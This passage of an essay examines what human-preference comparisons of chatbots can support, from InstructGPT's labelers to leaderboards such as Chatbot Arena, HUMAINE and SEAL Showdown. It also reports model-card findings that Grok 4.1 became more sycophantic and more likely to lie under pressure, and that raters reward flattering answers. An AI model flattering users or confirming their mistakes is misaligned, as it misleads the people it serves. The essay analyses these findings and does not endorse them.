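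The two studies don't show that askers and outsiders judge personalized answers differently. Participants in the memory study found the personalized answer no better about 61% of the time, close to the outside annotators' 54.6%. However, the prompts and models differed, and the memory study had selected pairs in which memories changed the answer substantially. Both groups of people were less impressed than the AI judges. To isolate the effect of having written the prompt, researchers would have to show the same personalized answers to the user and to an outsider.

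Some evidence suggests that users notice faults that automated tests miss. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that writes literature reviews tailored to a researcher's own papers. The tool did well with simulated users and AI judges. When 21 researchers tried it themselves, they were satisfied with 73% of what it produced but found nine kinds of error, such as profiles that overstated their expertise. AI judges never predicted the researchers' satisfaction better than a rule of always guessing the more common rating.

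### What users say after a bad answer

People also complain to chatbots without being asked for a rating. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected such complaints from real conversations and had two AI models revise the faulty answers with and without the complaint.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
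| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer when only the complaint had led to a fix | 34% | 54% |

The last row compares two revisions, only one of which fixed the problem. The judge, a stronger AI model, could also call a tie. It often missed the fix, and further tests suggested that it favored changes in style. A reward model trained on such a judge's labels would fail to learn much of what users had pointed out.

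The first two rows need some caution, because another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where an AI model planted errors in good answers and wrote the complaints about them. Complaints helped there too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%.

The study also provides little evidence about private context, because the researchers removed most of it. They kept only complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which were 47.9% of the total. For example, they excluded a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That complaint would be useful only to a model that could remember who was vegan. Excluding such complaints was sensible for training a general model, since most people who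 ask for pasta don't need a vegan recipe. But it means the gains in the table come from users who noticed faults that a careful outsider might also have found.

### How much of a choice is predictable

If private context often decides people's choices, those choices should be hard to predict from the conversation alone. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports an attempt to predict them this way. People in the UK and US talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and then picked a winner. By June 2026 the project had about 50,000 votes with a clear winner. Prolific's best predictors got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing.

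Adding an AI judge that read both conversations, along with the rater's own past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about one point. Demographics explained about 1% of the differences in how people judged. Prolific says close calls seemed to depend on things its measurements missed, including whether an answer fitted the person's specific situation. That seems to be private context, but some of the unpredictability could also come from people choosing inconsistently. Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat their comparisons, so it can't separate the two.

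In the memory study, the ten participants who repeated their comparisons preferred the same answer 68% of the time. By the formula used for InstructGPT's labelers, this means each person picks their usual favorite about 80% of the time. A predictor that knew everyone's favorite would therefore be right about 80% of the time, while Prolific's predictors reached 66%. Private context and other stable differences could account for at most the 14-point gap. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the ten people in the memory study were as consistent as the 23,707 in Prolific's.

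In Prolific's data, people who chose their own topics also tended to favor flattering answers. In the pooled votes, a standard increase in how much more one answer flattered the user than the other did multiplied its odds of winning by 1.33. The figure fell to 1.12 when Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength. A reward model trained on the pooled votes could therefore learn a bonus for flattery more than twice as large as the real one, even though every vote came from the person who had the conversation.

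## What each design entitles a developer to claim

Developers usually test a new model much as they collected its training data, by having people compare answers. They may then claim that people prefer the new model, or that it is more helpful or better aligned. Each of these claims goes beyond the comparison results, and how far it goes depends partly on who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers.

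### Five claims of increasing strength

Suppose raters picked a new model's answers over an old model's 65% of the time. The developer could make any of these claims:

| Claim | What else has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| These raters picked the new model's answers 65% of the time | Nothing, if the records are accurate | The records |
| People like these raters would too | The raters and prompts are a fair sample of some larger group | New raters from that group, judging new prompts |
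| Users prefer the new model | The raters choose as users would, on the things users ask | Users' own choices on their own requests |
| The new model serves users' interests | Users benefit from what they prefer | Users' later judgments, and what happened to them |
| The new model is aligned with human values | The model also treats people who never use it acceptably, by a standard worth adopting | Evidence about those people, and a moral argument for the standard |

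The order reflects how much a developer has to add to the comparisons. A claim lower in the table can be true when one above it is false. For example, a chatbot that tells every student about the Pell Grant may serve its users' interests overall, even though most of them would rather not read about it.

InstructGPT has good evidence for the claim about similar people. Besides hiring labelers who had produced no training data, Ouyang and colleagues split their training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the remaining group, so the models had learned little that was specific to individual labelers. But all the labelers came through the same two companies, so "similar people"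 here means other contractors OpenAI might have hired.

A developer with a broader sample can make a broader claim. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that more than 2,000 people in the UK and US tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models within a day of their release, in nearly 2,900 blind comparisons. Prolific describes the leaderboard as demographically representative, but people in two countries don't represent all of a chatbot's users. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a billion people use ChatGPT every week. The UK and US together have only about 400 million people, so most users must live elsewhere. A representative sample also counts someone who asks fifty questions a day as one person. "Users prefer it" could mean that most users do or that most requests get a preferred answer, and a few heavy users can make one true without the other.

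A developer needs evidence from after the rating to claim that a chatbot is good for users as well as preferred by them, because people rated the two shopping chatbots almost the same until they learned what they had bought.

No amount of rating data would justify the claim about human values. The sample leaves out people affected by someone else's use of the model, such as a person whose signature a user forges with a chatbot's help. Even if it included everyone affected, the developer would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other, and Ouyang and colleagues say it is impossible to train a system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

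### Whom OpenAI aligned InstructGPT to

In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues write that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and so "are not aligned with their users". In the introduction, they describe their solution more exactly, as aligning GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

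The two passages are consistent, because the remark about users concerns the older models. But someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that OpenAI had aligned InstructGPT with its users, even though contractors made the judgments.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe how labelers, researchers and customers each influenced the model's training. The labelers were paid, and were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, so the labels also reflect the researchers' preferences and, through them, OpenAI's. Customers' prompts largely determined which tasks the model was trained on. These customers weren't typical of language model users, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

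Customers build products for other people, the end users. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. So "aligned with users" is ambiguous, whatever the evidence for it. If a greeting-card company builds an app on the model, the company may want long, effusive messages, while the person with the sister wants a short one. The labelers couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they had no way to favor either.

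Ouyang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that labelers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. They suggest that different groups could have models adapted to their own values, and that labelers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group. How much more weight to give them is a moral decision that a developer would have to defend openly.

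This is more candid than most announcements since. Yet the same paper concludes that RLHF is very effective at making models "more helpful to users", more so than making them a hundred times larger. The evidence was labelers' choices, including their preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. The conclusion is very likely right, but it depends on customers agreeing with the labelers.

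### "Human preference" on a leaderboard

The full title of the Chatbot Arena paper calls it a platform for evaluating models "by Human Preference". Chiang and colleagues use the phrase mainly to distinguish their website from tests with an answer key, and in this sense it means only that people decide which answer wins. They write that visitors vote for "the better one" and, a few sentences later, for "the preferred answer". A visitor who thinks answer B is better written but would send answer A has to decide alone which judgment to report.

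Chiang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the prompts, which they describe as "representing real-world usage". Letting people type anything ensures that the questions are their own, but not that they ask the Arena what they would ask a chatbot in private. Chiang and colleagues also cite the experts' agreement with voters, which is relevant to whether the winning answers are good. The votes alone are enough to support the claim that visitors preferred those answers.

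Developers pay attention to these votes. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tells visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer leaderboard that comes closer to ordinary use. The company runs a chat application and occasionally offers users a comparison in the middle of a conversation, which they can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, they choose between an answer from the model they were already using and one from another model, and the conversation continues from the answer they chose. Scale AI reports that its users' median age is 31, that nearly a third live in Asia, and that 88.6% have a college degree. Readers can therefore see whose preferences the leaderboard records and that these users don't represent everyone.

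Even here, whether a developer can claim that "users prefer this model" may depend on how the scores are calculated. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to favor answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait made the model seem to be thinking harder. Scale AI therefore adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time, which moves Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

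The unadjusted ranking describes what users picked, while the adjusted one estimates what they would have picked if the answers had looked alike. The adjustment removes an error if long answers merely look thorough, but it removes part of a real preference if people choose them because they contain more of what they need. Votes alone aren't enough to tell which is the case, so a developer who cites such a ranking should state whether it is adjusted.

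### Two announcements

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a chatbot model, reports that the model "is preferred 64.78% of the time" over the one it replaced, based on two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic. xAI doesn't identify the judges. They may have been users choosing between answers to their own questions, as in ChatGPT's comparison mode, or outside raters reading other people's conversations. They could also have been AI models, since xAI used those to score answers when it trained Grok 4.1. xAI doesn't give the number of comparisons either, so the two decimal places mean little.

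Others overstated xAI's claim when they repeated it. xAI had reported a preference without giving reasons for it or saying who held it, but TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* said that users "statistically found the new model more useful, accurate, or engaging".

xAI also cited first place on LMArena, with "a commanding margin of 31 points" over the best model from any other company. On this kind of scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

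P(Grok wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)) ≈ 0.54

Excluding ties, voters would pick Grok 4.1 over that rival about 54% of the time. This is a real lead, but someone who heard only "first in human preference" would probably imagine a larger one.

On the same day, xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which includes evidence that bears on users' interests. In one test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for instance that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. On a separate test of whether a model lies under pressure, the rate rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without.

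These tests don't show that anyone preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them, and xAI also reported fewer factual errors when people were looking for information. But a model can win nearly two-thirds of its comparisons and still be more likely than an earlier version to confirm a user's mistake, and a reader would need both documents to know this.

OpenAI was clearer about its criteria when it launched a voice model in July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes comparisons with the company's older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparisons covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural each interaction felt. Human raters preferred the main version 75.7% of the time and a smaller one 69.2%, according to *One Model Talks Another One Thinks*.

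The announcement leaves out who the raters were and whether they had anything of their own to talk about. This hardly matters for interruptions, because anyone can tell when a voice model talks over them. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI used the same ratings to claim that GPT-Live gives better advice, but it does not use them that way. The company also plans to keep measuring emotional reliance after launch. Measuring this separately is sensible, because some people may come to rely too much on a voice they enjoyed for ten minutes.

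### What each kind of judgment can support

Outside raters are well suited to showing that a model meets a stated standard, such as leaving nothing important out of its summaries. The developer has to publish the standard so that readers know what the raters were looking for, and has to defend it because a model can meet a bad standard.

Publishing the instructions given to labelers lets readers argue with them. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged like this partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Readers who knew only that people preferred the model would have no idea where the hedging came from.

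OpenAI relied on stated reasons instead of a preference figure when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In its example, someone asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. OpenAI calls the new model's answer stronger because it addresses the question first, identifies wind as the main problem and keeps only the details the rider needs. This is a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, and readers can make their own because OpenAI printed both models' answers. They might not all agree, because which details are needed depends partly on the rider. Some riders would want to know the speed of the gusts, which the older model gave.

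OpenAI also reported that on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Qualified outsiders can check a claim like this better than most of the people who ask such questions.

First-person judgments instead support the claim that these askers chose these answers to their own requests at the time. This claim can be valuable if the askers had real needs and private context. The developer should still give the dates of the judgments, because Chatbot Arena's voters became harder to please within a year. The developer should also describe the askers and report how many of their prompts were staged.

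Neither kind of judgment supports a claim about welfare by itself, because both usually come before the result.

### Testing whether raters can stand in for users

A developer that has only outside raters can test how well their judgments match those of users. With users' permission, it could take a random sample of real requests soon after people make them. Each user would compare two answers to their own request with the models' names hidden, and an outside rater would compare the same two under the usual instructions. Some people in both groups should judge the same answers again a few days later to show how consistent they are.

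Suppose 500 requests produce these results:

| | Outsider picks the new model | Outsider picks the old model |
|---|---|---|
| **Asker picks the new model** | 210 | 50 |
| **Asker picks the old model** | 90 | 150 |

Outsiders picked the new model 60% of the time and askers 52%, so the gap is 8 points. The agreement rate is 72%, similar to InstructGPT's, and would have hidden this. Only the 140 requests on which the two disagreed affect the gap. With b = 90, c = 50 and n = 500,

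standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.023

The true gap is therefore probably between 3 and 13 points. The developer can claim that raters following its instructions prefer the new model, but it can't yet claim that users do, because the true figure behind the askers' 52% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 56%.

The developer can also use the paired sample to estimate how much the rest of their data adds. Suppose outsiders have judged another 10,000 requests of the same kind. With the level of agreement in this example, combining those judgments with the paired sample in the most efficient way would estimate the askers' preference about as precisely as increasing the number of askers from 500 to 610.

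The developer should report the gap separately for different kinds of request. If it is close to zero for code and large for personal messages, as it might be, outside raters could keep judging code. The overall figure will probably understate the gap, though, because people are least likely to share the requests where private context matters most.

The developer would then follow up with the askers after a couple of weeks to find out whether they used the answer, what happened, and whether they would still choose it. Time spent with the chatbot would be a poor substitute, for the reason Ouyang and colleagues gave about customers. Google had a partial check of this kind when its traffic data contradicted outside raters' judgments of a ranking change.

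In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) carried out the comparison part of such a check to test whether AI models can stand in for people. They used 90 scenarios in which a chatbot must do an everyday task, such as answering an email, using material that contains private information. GPT-5 wrote one response to each scenario. At least five people from a group of 94 judged each response for helpfulness and privacy, and five AI models answered the same questions five times each.

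| Judges | Agreement, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) |
|---|---|
| People judging the same response | 0.36 |
| One AI model judging it repeatedly | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| The five AI models with each other | 0.78 |

Each AI model's scores had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's average scores, from 0.24 to 0.68. Disagreement among the people probably explains only part of why the correlations were not higher, since it limits them to very roughly 0.86 by the formula used for DUO's outsiders. A developer who consulted only the models would have seen consistent verdicts and might have mistaken them for accurate ones.

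The written explanations help to show who was right, and some reveal plain errors by the AI models. In one scenario, someone asks a friend for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5's reply describes another friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five people noticed that this didn't answer the question, while all five AI models called it helpful every time. In another scenario, all five people considered the credit card details sensitive, but one AI model said there was no financial data.

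Participants also disagreed with each other. When GPT-5 drafted a message to a childcare network that included the children's names, three participants thought it violated privacy norms and two thought it was fine. Overall, participants judged that a response respected their own privacy preferences 83% of the time, but in 95% of scenarios at least one participant gave a different rating from the others. The claim that users find the responses private is therefore true on average but false for many individuals. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), which compared 13 AI models with 677 people, likewise found that capturing a general notion of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions.

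Wu and colleagues' participants were outside raters, although the researchers call them users. The children in the message weren't theirs. Participants said they would use the response in 84% of cases, but none of them had to send it. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that people's stated attitudes to privacy weren't always the strongest predictor of what they did. To complete the check, researchers would need to ask the people whose emails these were, and then see what they sent.

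| Design | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters judge customers' prompts, as for InstructGPT | Raters following these instructions favor the model, or it meets a published standard | Users prefer the model | Askers' choices between the same answers |
| Paid workers judge answers to their own, mostly staged prompts, as in Anthropic's helpfulness data | These workers found the answers more helpful in conversations held for the task | People who need help prefer the model | Judgments from people with real requests |
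| Volunteers or users judge their own conversations, as on Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown | These askers preferred the model when they voted | Users in general prefer the model, or benefit from it | How the voters differ from other users, and what they think later |
| A demographically representative sample judges its own conversations, as on HUMAINE | People in the countries sampled tend to prefer the model | This product's users prefer it | A sample that reflects who uses the product and for what |
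| AI models judge the answers, as in the privacy study | The answers score well with these AI models | People find the answers helpful and private | Judgments from the people whose information it is |
| Askers and outsiders judge the same requests, and the developer follows up | Outsiders can or can't stand in for these askers, whose choices did or didn't hold up | The model is aligned with human values | Effects on other people, and a defense of how the developer weighs them |
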